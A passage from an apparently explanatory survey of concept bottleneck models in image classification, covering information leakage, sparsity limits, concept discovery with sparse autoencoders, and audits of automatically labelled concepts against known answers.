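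VLG-CBM is the most accurate in every row. With the backbone trained on birds, it comes within a percentage point of the same network without a bottleneck, which scored 76.70%. LaBo's results partly reflect how it was tested. LaBo is designed to let every class use thousands of phrases, and the researchers had to add a sparse final layer to it.

Srivastava and colleagues take the random layer's low accuracy at an NEC of 5 as a sign that the limit controls leakage. The results with CLIP backbones support this, but the last row, which uses a backbone trained on birds, doesn't. With that backbone, the random layer identified 68.91% of the birds, over 15 points more than the label-free CBM. VLG-CBM's lead over the random layer was only 7 points, compared with 35 with the CLIP backbone.

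The bird-trained backbone had already learned to separate the 200 species, so its features for birds of one species are probably close together. For each species, training can then select the five of the 512 random scores that best distinguish it from the others.

### What the limit leaves uncontrolled

NEC limits the number of scores a class uses but not how much information each score carries. In the two-species example, the "black wings" score alone identifies the species, because it is 0.97 for one and 0.93 for the other. A model that relies on this leak needs only one non-zero weight per class, so its NEC is 1.

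The measure also puts methods that share concepts across classes at a disadvantage. Yan and colleagues developed a method that selects a small set of phrases for all classes to share. Because its final layer uses every phrase for every class, its NEC equals the total number of phrases. At an NEC of 5, it had only five phrases for all 200 species, while VLG-CBM could use a different five for each, and it identified 3.63% of the birds. In their own experiments, which used a different CLIP backbone, Yan and colleagues reached 60.27% with 32 shared phrases, a list that a person can read in full. NEC therefore measures the length of the explanation for one class, not the number of concepts a person must understand to follow the whole model.

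The NEC limit does make short explanations more faithful to the model. Many CBMs show users only the concepts with the largest contributions, even though the others also affect the answer. Srivastava and colleagues tested bird models by keeping only the five largest weights per class. This changed 49.21% of the label-free CBM's predictions and 81.40% of LaBo's, neither of which had an NEC limit. It changed only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's, but that was almost guaranteed because VLG-CBM was trained with an average of five weights per class.

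In a user study with 200 images, three crowd workers per image compared VLG-CBM's top five concepts with the label-free CBM's. The average rating was 3.33, a modest preference for VLG-CBM on a scale where 3 means that the two explanations are equally reasonable and 5 means that VLG-CBM's is much more reasonable. However, an explanation can seem reasonable without being the reason for the model's answer.

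Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the scores more directly on Elements, a dataset of artificial images showing shapes with known colours and textures. VLG-CBM's trained final layer identified every object. When they replaced that layer with the correct rule for deriving the object from its concepts, accuracy fell to 4%, close to the roughly 3% expected from guessing. The trained layer's perfect accuracy therefore did not show that the concept scores were correct. Elements is a hard test for the detector, because simple shapes on a white background are very different from the photographs Grounding DINO was trained on.

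On the same dataset, Schmalwasser and colleagues also found leakage in a post-hoc CBM they had trained on correct labels from the task itself, even though its concept layer made no mistakes. With a trained final layer, the model scored 0.56 on NICC, a leakage measure on which the correct rule scores zero by definition.

### Does a non-linear layer prevent leakage?

Tapli and colleagues tried to prevent the linear collapse by building the concept layer from two linear layers separated by a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. They trained these layers to reproduce a vision-language model's scores for the concepts, and then trained a linear final layer on their outputs.

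With this design, the choice of concepts does affect accuracy. Replacing GPT-3's concepts with random strings made almost no difference to a linear CBM on ImageNet100, but it lowered the non-linear CBM's accuracy by roughly 25 points, from about 85% to about 60%. That is still far above the 1% expected from guessing, so a large amount of leakage remains.

The algebra helps to explain why. If W₁ and W₂ are the two layers around the ReLU, the class totals are

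W_F W₂ ReLU(W₁z).

The ReLU keeps W₁ from merging with W₂, but W₂ and W_F still merge into one matrix. The concept scores are now a linear function of the hidden units, ReLU(W₁z), just as they were of the backbone's features in the linear CBM. With enough independent concepts, the final layer can recover the hidden units regardless of what the concepts are called.

The ReLU doesn't have to remove information about the photograph either. For any number a, ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a. If a is −2, the two hidden units give 0 and 2, and their difference is −2. A wide enough hidden layer can therefore preserve every feature. Accuracy may be lower with random strings because training shapes the hidden units to predict the strings' scores, which can discard information about the class. Tapli and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

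Applying a non-linear function to the concept scores isn't a reliable fix. The proof by Schmalwasser and colleagues for flat subspaces also covers any invertible function, such as tanh. A final classifier that can invert the function recovers the original features exactly.

Margeloiu and colleagues found leakage on knee x-rays in older joint CBMs that had deep, non-linear concept predictors. A non-linear layer therefore doesn't prevent leakage, although it does prevent the exact collapse into a linear classifier. Tapli and colleagues call for further tests of whether their final models leak.

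### Recovering the lost accuracy

The non-linear layer makes the CBM less accurate, so Tapli and colleagues also use distillation. They train a linear classifier directly on the backbone's features and add a loss that pulls the CBM's outputs towards that classifier's. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet100, where the direct classifier reached 91.30%.

| Concept layer | Without distillation | With distillation |
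|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96 | 90.37 |
| Non-linear | 82.27 | 85.56 |

On Places365, distillation raised the non-linear CBM's accuracy from 33.64% to 35.44%, still far below the direct classifier's 47.33%.

Distillation trains the final layer to imitate a classifier that uses no concepts. It can't add information to the concept scores, because training fits the concept layer before the final layer. But if leaked information helps the final layer imitate that classifier, the final layer will rely on it more. The accuracy gains alone don't show whether this happened.

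### An entropy measure for concept lists

Random concepts are easier to deal with if designers can recognise an irrelevant list before training. Tapli and colleagues propose an entropy measure for this. They score every concept on an image with a vision-language model and standardise the scores. They keep the 100 highest, turn them into shares p₁ to p₁₀₀ with a softmax, and calculate

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ.

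They then average H over all images. Another version averages the scores within each class first. If all 100 shares are equal, H is log 100, or about 4.61. A lower value means that a few concepts stand out, which the researchers expect from a relevant list.

The results depend heavily on the vision-language model. The table gives the average entropy per image for SAIL, the model used in most of the experiments, and for CLIP. The relevant concept lists are GPT-3's concepts for ImageNet100 and Places365 and the human-written attributes for birds.

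| Dataset | SAIL: relevant | SAIL: Roman law | CLIP: relevant | CLIP: Roman law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 3.660 | 4.504 | 4.479 | 4.480 |
| Birds | 4.305 | 4.491 | 4.456 | 4.422 |
| Places365 | 3.077 | 4.505 | 4.482 | 4.472 |

With SAIL, the difference on ImageNet100 is large. An entropy of 3.660 is equivalent to equal shares among about 39 concepts, and 4.504 to equal shares among about 90. With CLIP, the two lists are almost tied on ImageNet100, and the Roman law list has the lower entropy on both birds and scenes. These CLIP results contradict the paper's claim that the measure clearly separates relevant from irrelevant concepts across all models and datasets. They also limit the measure's use, because many CBMs rely on CLIP.

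Tapli and colleagues also used the measure to clean up a list that was 75% bird attributes and 25% random words. They repeatedly removed the concept whose removal lowered the entropy most. They report that random words made up 17.9% of the concepts removed, compared with 13.7% when they removed concepts at random. Both figures are puzzlingly low, since random removal should give about 25%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the measure finds irrelevant concepts.

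A measure that reliably detected irrelevant concepts would still not detect missing ones. If a list of bird concepts leaves out eye colour, the scores for the other concepts stay the same, and the entropy can be as low as for a complete list.

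## Concepts discovered in the model and named afterwards

If a list of bird concepts leaves out eye colour, the features of a network trained on many photographs may still encode it. Some researchers therefore look for concepts in the features and name them afterwards. This can make a concept set more complete without anyone having to think of every concept, but a discovered concept may not match anything people have a word for.

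### Splitting CLIP's features into units

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active units. An encoder turns CLIP's features for an image, a, into a long list of activations, z, none of which can be negative. Each unit also has a dictionary vector. The decoder multiplies each dictionary vector by its unit's activation and adds up the results to give a reconstruction, â. Training minimises

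‖â − a‖² + λ Σ_j z_j.

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most activations at zero. Suppose there are only two features, and the dictionary contains (1, 0) for "red", (0, 1) for "bird" and (0.6, 0.8) for "cardinal". The decoder can rebuild the features (1.2, 1.6) from "red" at 1.2 and "bird" at 1.6, or from "cardinal" at 2. The activations add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the single, more specific unit.

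For a version of CLIP with 1,024 features, the autoencoder had 8,192 units. Rao and colleagues trained it without labels on CC3M, a collection of web images. To name a unit, they compared its dictionary vector with CLIP's text embeddings of 20,000 common English words and took the word with the highest cosine similarity, so every unit got a name even if no word matched it closely.

The same units can serve as the bottleneck for many tasks, because only the final linear layer needs class labels. The table gives accuracy in percent for models built on this version of CLIP.

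| Model | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on CLIP's features | 73.3 | 53.4 | 88.7 | 70.3 |
| Discover-then-Name | 72.9 | 53.5 | 87.6 | 67.5 |
| Label-free CBM | 67.5 | 49.0 | 86.4 | 65.1 |
| LaBo | 68.9 | – | 87.9 | 69.1 |

Discover-then-Name comes close to the direct classifier's accuracy, but a large set of random concepts can too, so its accuracy is not evidence that the names are right.

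Accuracy seems to depend on using many units. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, counted how many concepts make up 95% of the absolute contributions to a class total, averaged over images and classes. When they held this number to five, Discover-then-Name reached only 46.7% accuracy on ImageNet and 38.2% on birds. Rao and colleagues report that explanations with very few concepts lose little accuracy, but they counted the concepts needed to reach 90% of an image's total, which is probably easier to meet.

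### How well the names fit

Rao and colleagues asked 22 people to judge 15 of the 8,192 units. For each unit, participants saw the twelve images that activated it most and rated whether the images shared a concept and whether the name described it. The units scored better than CLIP's original features on both questions. But ratings were lower when the cosine between a unit's dictionary vector and its name's embedding was lower, and units with the lowest cosines often had no recognisable concept. The study drew five units from the 2,000 with the lowest cosines, which is too few to estimate how many units are meaningless.

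A second check used SUN Attributes, a collection of scenes labelled with 102 attributes. These attributes replaced the 20,000 words as the possible names. The measure was the Jaccard index, which divides the number of correctly detected attributes by that number plus all misses and false alarms. A score of 20 out of 100 therefore means four errors for every correct detection. The discovered units scored 18.3, compared with 22.0 for scoring the attributes directly with CLIP.

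Some units get the wrong name because the right one is missing from the vocabulary. Two units were both named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those phrases to the vocabulary gave each unit the right name. Removing the word for bridge instead produced the names "prague" and "lisbon".

The names can still be good enough to edit a model with. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds always on water. They kept five units per class, and those for land birds were named "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and the puzzling "clic". Deleting every unit not named after a bird raised accuracy on mixed backgrounds from 82.8% to 89.4%.

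All the remaining names were kinds of bird. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoder didn't find fine details such as body parts, which they attribute to the training images and the vocabulary. The sparsity penalty may also contribute, since it can favour one concept, "cardinal", over two, "red" and "bird".

### Filling the gaps in an existing list

Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, start with named concepts and add only a few more. Their starting list combines a general concept library with ConceptNet entries for the task, and CLIP scores each concept. They then add a small number of unnamed vectors with random starting values. If f is CLIP's image embedding, W contains the text embeddings of the named concepts and U contains the unnamed vectors, the class totals are

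g(Wf) + r(Uf),

where g and r are linear layers. Each training step first adjusts g to classify images from the named concepts alone. It then fixes g and adjusts r and U to correct the remaining errors. This resembles the residual in a post-hoc CBM, but it can use only a few directions in the embedding.

The next stage removes the unnamed vectors one at a time. For each one, Shang and colleagues add a new vector, v, to the named concepts and minimise

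L_Y(named concepts and v) + 0.1 · [1 − mean of v's five highest cosines with the bank],

plus a penalty on the layer's weights. The bank consists of nouns and adjectives from descriptions of photographs. The second term pulls v towards entries that already have names.

The new vector starts near the average of the existing concept embeddings, and its loss doesn't involve the unnamed vectors. It therefore replaces a removed vector but need not encode the same information. v is also close to five entries but not necessarily identical to any of them, so the closest entry's name may fit only roughly.

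On CIFAR-10, a model with 237 starting concepts and 10 discovered ones reached 88.0%, against 88.6% for a linear classifier on the same CLIP features. On CIFAR-100, a model with 372 starting concepts and 15 discovered ones reached 67.9%, against 70.0% for the linear classifier. The table shows the effect of discovery on six other tasks, in percent. The first five come from LAD, a collection of photographs with human attribute labels.

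| Task | Linear classifier | CBM with human labels | Before discovery | After discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 94.3 | 89.6 | 79.0 | 89.8 |
| Electronics | 86.6 | 78.3 | 77.1 | 80.5 |
| Fruits | 73.9 | 55.4 | 43.6 | 66.2 |
| Hairstyles | 49.2 | 33.9 | 14.3 | 38.6 |
| Vehicles | 86.7 | 79.1 | 75.5 | 83.0 |
| Birds | 72.1 | 65.1 | 59.9 | 62.4 |

Discovery closed about three quarters of the gap to the linear classifier on fruits but only a fifth on birds. Shang and colleagues suggest that common words can't express the small differences between bird species and that such tasks need a specialised bank. Their method can find a gap in the concept set that nobody noticed, but it can name only concepts already in the bank.

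The evidence for the names consists mainly of examples. The concept "nectar" helped separate honeybees from dragonflies, and "rough" separated hawthorns from peaches. Few photographs of bees show nectar, so the "nectar" score probably reflects CLIP's association of the word with bees, as with "thorns" and roses.

Shang and colleagues also introduced a measure of concept utilisation efficiency:

CUE = 10,000 × accuracy / (N × L̄),

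where N is the number of concepts and L̄ is the average number of letters in each. Their CIFAR-10 model has 247 concepts averaging seven letters, so its CUE is 8,803 / 1,729 ≈ 5.09. A label-free CBM scored 5.06, and a post-hoc CBM with 175 concepts scored 5.11 despite an accuracy of only 80.4%. The measure rewards brevity too strongly. A model that guesses at random among the ten classes and has a single seven-letter concept would score about 143.

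### Concepts shown as pictures

A discovered concept doesn't need a name if people can recognise it from examples. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, represent each concept by the image crops that match it best. Their method works with any image backbone. It puts the features of all the training images in a matrix, A, and looks for two smaller matrices, U and C, that minimise ‖A − UC‖². The rows of C are the concept vectors, and U contains the non-negative amounts of each concept in each image.

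A concept's score is the cosine between its vector and the image's features. Before classification, the model subtracts a learned offset from each score, keeps the k highest results and sets the others to zero. On ImageNet, about 42 of the 3,000 concepts affected the class totals for a given image, compared with 4,238 in a label-free CBM. The model's accuracy was 79.3% on ImageNet and 75.0% on birds, compared with 80.9% and 76.7% for the original network.

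Random concept vectors lost accuracy quickly as k fell, while the discovered ones did not. This is good evidence that the discovered vectors summarise the features efficiently, but not that people can understand them. To assess this, Schrodi and colleagues ran a user study, in which participants strongly preferred the model's explanations to those of a label-free CBM. They also tested a concept without naming it, by removing a saw blade from a photograph. The matching concept's score fell from about 0.5 to 0.25.

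Pictures take longer to interpret than words, so the researchers also asked GPT-4o to name the concepts. Many of the names were poor, especially for abstract concepts, and they had to correct some and write others themselves.

### Relabelling images to fit the name

Autoencoders can have more than 100,000 units, too many to name by hand. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers usually ask a language model what the inputs that activate a unit have in common. *Concepts from Representations* then has a language model rate the resulting concepts and drops those with low ratings, such as descriptions of the background.

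De Santis and colleagues treat a discovered concept's name as a hypothesis. They train a sparse autoencoder on an ordinary image classifier, then ask GPT-4.1 to name a unit after showing it ten images that activate the unit and ten that don't, including close lookalikes. GPT-4.1 then labels up to 1,000 images for the named concept, with the unit's 25 strongest images as a reference. A new concept layer learns from these labels, and its outputs serve as the concept scores instead of the unit's activations.

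This makes the score match the name more closely, but it can lose part of the discovered concept. If GPT-4.1 names a unit "dark head" when it responds to red eyes, the new score may track dark heads and no longer reflect eye colour.

Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $45 for the 278 bird concepts and $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. With an average of five contributing concepts, the model identified 73.7% of the birds, compared with 76.7% for the original network. On ImageNet, the figures were 72.2% and 76.2%.

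The concept scores agreed well with GPT-4.1's labels for test images, with average AUCs of 0.90 on birds and 0.89 on ImageNet. De Santis and colleagues note that these labels aren't ground truth, so the result shows only that the model can learn them consistently. The bird model also leaked information, since random words gave similar accuracy to the real concept names when ten or more concepts contributed. The real names gave higher accuracy only when the limit on contributing concepts was between three and five.

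### Labelled and discovered concepts together

Even a very large autoencoder can miss concepts that a user wants. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 65,536 units on CLIP features of ImageNet photographs. They used an automatic tool to match each unit to a concept from a list. Of the 1,197 concepts in Broden, 96.3% had at least one matching unit, but only 72.8% and 55.3% of the concepts in two longer lists related to ImageNet did. Some concepts may have gone unmatched only because the tool chose a synonym instead.

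Kulkarni and colleagues also tested whether activating a unit made a vision-language model describe a blank image with the unit's name. Only 19% of units scored above average both on this test and on how well the name fitted. The cut-offs are averages, so the other 81% are not necessarily useless. Their method removes the weakest units and adds supervised ones for concepts on the user's list that the remaining units don't cover.

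Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, combines labelled and discovered concepts on a much larger scale. Guide Labs trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, according to the company's *Steerling-8B* (2026). Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports about 33,000 labelled concepts and 100,000 discovered ones.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains the design. At each position in the text, the network computes a vector h and splits it into three parts:

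h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for the labelled concepts, u is the corresponding sum for the discovered concepts, and ε is the remainder. A linear output layer turns k + u + ε into a score for every possible token, so each concept's contribution to a token's score can be calculated exactly. The split would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless, because ε is defined as whatever k and u leave over.

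The labelled concepts came from tags that a language model wrote for 44 million passages. Guide Labs grouped 14 million distinct tags into 33,732 concepts and trained a smaller model to label the rest of the text. Training fits the discovered concepts to what remains of h after subtracting the labelled concepts present in the passage. A penalty reduces the linear correlation between u and k, but other kinds of dependence can remain. Training also drops ε at random so that the model relies on it less.

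On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This suggests that a concept layer doesn't have to make a language model much weaker, but the benchmarks don't test whether the names fit the concepts.

Guide Labs tested names for 34 of the labelled concepts. Participants saw words typical of passages containing each concept and rated how well several names fitted. Automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other participants 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72. The study didn't cover the discovered concepts, which Guide Labs identifies afterwards from the tokens that each concept's vector promotes most.

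The company also measures the share of a prediction that comes from the concepts, by dividing the absolute contributions of k and u by those of all three parts. If k contributes 1, u contributes 8 and ε contributes 1, the result is 90%, but the labelled concepts (k) account for only 10%.

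## Automatic concept labels checked against known answers

A concept can contribute heavily to an answer even if its automatic name or label is wrong. Two audits from 2026 looked for such mistakes using images with known concept values. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compared surrogate labels with human labels on three datasets. Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images to test whether concept scores still lead to the right answer when the final layer uses them as if they were correct.

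### The experts' list for every model

In the first audit, every model uses the dataset's own concept list, so differences in concept quality come from labelling and training, not from the choice of concepts. The researchers changed only the wording, for example from "has_wing_color::white" to "white wing".

Shapes3d contains computer-generated pictures of one object in a room. Its 42 concepts are the possible colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's possible sizes and shapes, so exactly five are present in each picture. The task is to detect a red pill. For the faces in CelebA, the models predict gender from the other 39 attributes. The bird task uses the usual 112 concepts.

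The audit tested three annotators: CLIP, the object detector Grounding DINO, and LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that answers questions about images. The table gives each annotator's precision (the share of its labels that are correct), followed by its recall (the share of the concepts present that it labels).

| Annotator | Shapes3d | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
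| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

On Shapes3d, guessing one colour, size and shape from each group would be right about 13% of the time, so LLaVA did no better than chance. For faces and birds, the figures seem to average the results for "present" and "absent", which is the usual meaning of "macro" precision and recall. Guessing would then give about 0.5, and CLIP's labels for birds are only slightly better than that. CLIP also had some help, because the researchers used true labels from part of the test set to convert its scores into yes-or-no answers.

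Grounding DINO's precision and recall on birds look too high. They imply that the detector agreed with the species-level labels on at least 95% of entries, while Saralajew and colleagues found that people who had looked at each photograph agreed with those labels on only about 82%. The design of VLG-CBM may explain this, because Srivastava and colleagues ask the detector only about concepts listed for the image's class. If the audit kept this step and took each species' list from the expert table, the detector could hardly report a concept that the species lacks. The audit doesn't report whether it did this.

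In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, the prompt given to LLaVA starts by naming the image's class, which is the species for birds and the gender for faces. LLaVA's answer about lipstick may therefore depend partly on the prompt identifying the person as a woman.

### Concept scores that seem worse than guessing

The audit then trained CBMs on these labels and measured their concept predictions by what it describes as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). On that scale, 0.5 is chance, and 0.25 would mean a model usually ranks birds without a concept above birds that have it. Ten of the 12 results for models trained on surrogate labels are below 0.5.

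These figures are more likely to be areas under a precision-recall curve, which shows how precision changes as the threshold is lowered and more predictions count as positive. Random scores then give an area equal to the share of positive labels. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested the label-free CBM, LaBo and VLG-CBM on the same datasets. The models' task performance barely changed, but their ROC areas were much higher than the audit's AUCs. For example, LaBo on Shapes3d had a ROC area of 0.72, compared with an AUC of 0.31 in the audit.

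Debole and colleagues report that 14% of labels are positive for Shapes3d, 22% for faces and 20% for birds. An audit score of 0.25 on birds is therefore slightly better than guessing. The concept predictions are still poor, but most are not inversely related to the true labels.

### How the leakage measure works

LEAK, the audit's leakage measure, compares linear classifiers trained on the true concept values with others trained on the predicted scores. The researchers add the concepts one at a time, starting with those whose true values correlate least with the answer. For each list length ℓ, gap_ℓ is the F1 score with predicted scores minus the F1 score with true values, where F1 combines precision and recall in one number. They set negative gaps to zero, average the gaps over all k list lengths, and divide by the largest average possible:

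LEAK = (1/k) Σ_ℓ max(gap_ℓ, 0) / Z, where Z = 1 − (1/k) Σ_ℓ F1_true(ℓ).

Suppose there are two concepts. The true values give F1 scores of 0.5 with the first concept and 0.9 with both, and the predicted scores give 0.8 and 0.85. The gaps are 0.3 and −0.05, which average 0.15 when the negative gap is counted as zero. The F1 scores from the true values average 0.7, which is 0.3 below the maximum of 1, so LEAK is 0.15/0.3 = 0.5.

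Starting with the weakest concepts makes leaks easier to see. If "big lips" is a weak predictor of gender but its predicted score identifies gender well, the first few gaps will be large.

The researchers checked the LEAK measure on 16 artificial concepts, only four of which determined the answer. Random scores gave a LEAK of 0.02, and true values with added noise gave 0.001. Scores made from the answer plus noise gave between 0.58 and 0.96, depending on the amount of noise. Mixing the concepts with each other gave about 0.6 whether the mixing was slight or complete, so the measure detects mixing but not its degree.

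LEAK also tends to be low for models that perform badly on the task, because their scores contain little information about the answer, so a value near zero is reassuring only if the model is also accurate.

### Good answers from poor concepts

The audit's other two measures examine how the concept scores relate to one another. For disentanglement, the researchers train a random forest, a combination of many decision trees, to predict each true concept from all the predicted scores. They then calculate P_ij, the share of score i's usefulness that goes towards predicting concept j. The disentanglement of score i is

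D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_k P_ij.

This measure is 1 if the score helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it helps to predict all k concepts equally. It doesn't depend on the score's name, so a score called "red" that helps to predict only "blue" would also get 1.

Impurity allows for correlations between real concepts, such as beards and moustaches. It compares how well the predicted scores predict each concept with how well the true values do, and it is 0 if the two patterns match.

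In the results table, "LLaVA labels" is a plain CBM trained on LLaVA's answers. The ROC areas come from the follow-up by Debole and colleagues, which didn't include that CBM.

| Dataset | Model | Task F1 | Concept AUC | ROC area | Leakage | Disentanglement | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | Human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| | LLaVA labels | 0.54 | 0.17 | – | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
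| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Faces | Human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| | LLaVA labels | 0.95 | 0.51 | – | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
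| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Birds | Human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| | LLaVA labels | 0.66 | 0.43 | – | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The label-free CBM shows the problem most clearly. It detects red pills almost perfectly, although its scores contain little information about the object's shape. Its score for "green object" also responds to green and lime-coloured floors and walls, so a user who sees a high score can't tell what in the picture is green. This fits the earlier evidence that CLIP is unreliable at matching attributes to objects.

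On face images, all the models trained on surrogate labels predict gender at least as well as the one trained on human labels, but their concept scores are much worse. VLG-CBM has a task F1 of 0.98, but its area under the ROC curve for concepts is only 0.62. The LLaVA model has nearly the highest possible leakage, perhaps because its training labels depended on the stated gender.

The face task also shows the effect of an incomplete concept set. Even with all 39 concepts, every model's predicted concept scores identified gender better than the true concept values did, so the scores must carry information that isn't on the list. This leakage occurred even in the model trained on human labels, where it came mostly from a few concepts, especially "big lips" and "bald".

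The results for birds differ because the 112 true concept values already identify the species. Predicted scores can therefore outperform the true values only on shorter concept lists, which keeps leakage low. VLG-CBM has by far the best concept scores of the models trained on surrogate labels, but this may be because its labels contain class information. LaBo did poorly on the task because it was the only model without a backbone trained on birds.

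The audited models identified fewer birds correctly than their designers reported for the original versions, which had longer concept lists, with 370 concepts for the label-free CBM, 723 for VLG-CBM and at least 2,000 for LaBo. The researchers suggest that the longer lists let through more information about the species, which is consistent with the experiments with random concepts.

Across 75 training runs, models with more accurate concepts were also better disentangled, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Leakage was not correlated with disentanglement or impurity. Human labels gave the most accurate and best-separated concepts on every dataset, but not always the least leakage.

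### Replacing the final layer with the correct rule

A trained final layer can compensate for wrong concept scores. If the "red" score is high for blue objects, the layer can learn to treat a high "red" score as evidence for blue. Schmalwasser and colleagues prevented this by replacing the trained layer with the correct rule, which identifies a "red striped square" from the concepts "red", "striped" and "square". The rule works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

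The images show 36 kinds of object and come from Elements, the artificial dataset on which VLG-CBM failed this test. The researchers first trained post-hoc CBMs with correct concept labels but on different kinds of images. They then trained label-free CBMs and a VLG-CBM on the task's own images with imperfect labels. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training images | Concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Trained final layer | Correct rule |
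|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the task | Correct | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | Correct | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | Correct | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| Visually different, such as abstract patterns | Correct | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| From the task | 25% flipped at random | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| From the task | CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| From the task | DINOv3, a newer vision model | 58 | 100 | 78 |
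| From the task | Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

Task accuracy with the trained final layer does not show any of the failures, and all eight models look equally good by that measure. With concepts learned from visually different images, the trained layer still identifies every object, while the correct rule gets only 21% right.

The test counts an object as correct only if its shape, colour and texture are all right. If each were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 51% of objects would count as correct.

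Concept accuracy alone can overstate or understate how well a model identifies objects. Grounding DINO rarely detected the concepts in these images. A model trained on its labels can be right about most concepts by calling them absent, but that gives it little basis for identifying the object. In the second row, concept accuracy is only 70%, yet the rule works almost perfectly. That model's learned concept directions are close to the correct ones, with an average cosine of 0.97, so its scores probably rank the colours, shapes and textures correctly but fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

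### Why random mistakes do less damage

CLIP's labels did far more harm than randomly flipping a quarter of the correct labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues explain the difference by examining how training sets the weights of the concept layer.

Let s be the model's score for "black wings" on a photograph, c the true label, c̃ the surrogate label, and f one of the backbone's features. For a linear layer with the usual logarithmic loss, training adjusts the weight on f until the average of (s − c̃)f is zero. With the true labels, it would stop when the average of (s − c)f was zero. The two quantities differ by a term that contains only the labelling errors:

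average of (s − c)f = average of (s − c̃)f + average of (c̃ − c)f.

Training on surrogate labels makes the first term on the right zero, so the weights are also correct for the true labels if the second term is zero for every feature.

The error c̃ − c is 1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 for a correct label. Suppose f is 1 for dark backgrounds and −1 for light ones, and an annotator makes ten false alarms and ten misses in 100 photographs. If both kinds of mistake are split evenly between dark and light backgrounds, the products of error and feature add up to zero. If all the false alarms are on dark backgrounds and all the misses on light ones, the product is 1 for every mistake, and the average over the 100 photographs is 0.2. Training then gives the background too much weight, so the "black wings" score partly measures whether the background is dark, and adding more photographs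 with the same pattern of mistakes won't correct this.

This argument doesn't quite cover the experiment with random flips. Flipping a label produces a miss when the concept is present and a false alarm when it is absent, so the errors are correlated with any feature that tracks the concept. The concept predictions remain correct because most labels are still correct. With a quarter of the labels flipped, 75% of birds with black wings are labelled "present", and so are 25% of the others. The model learns scores near 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 1 and 0, which are less confident but still on the right sides of 0.5.

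Random labelling errors can therefore harm a model if they are mostly in one direction. If an annotator misses 60% of black wings at random and never labels other wings as black, the ideal score for a bird with black wings is 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would then classify the concept as absent in every photograph, although it would still rank the birds correctly.

Schmalwasser and colleagues measure systematic error as the average absolute correlation between each concept's labelling errors and each backbone feature. On Elements, this was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Grounding DINO is the best annotator by this measure, but the correct rule reverses the order, with 4% for Grounding DINO, 54% for CLIP and 78% for DINOv3. The correlations are a poor basis for choosing an annotator because they differ very little and don't reflect how many mistakes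 each annotator makes. Calculating them also requires true labels.

The correlations are more useful as evidence that mistakes in automatic labels are also systematic on real photographs. On 50 of the bird concepts, the errors of all three annotators correlated significantly with the backbone's features, while random flips produced no more significant correlations than expected by chance.

### Estimating the damage to borrowed concepts

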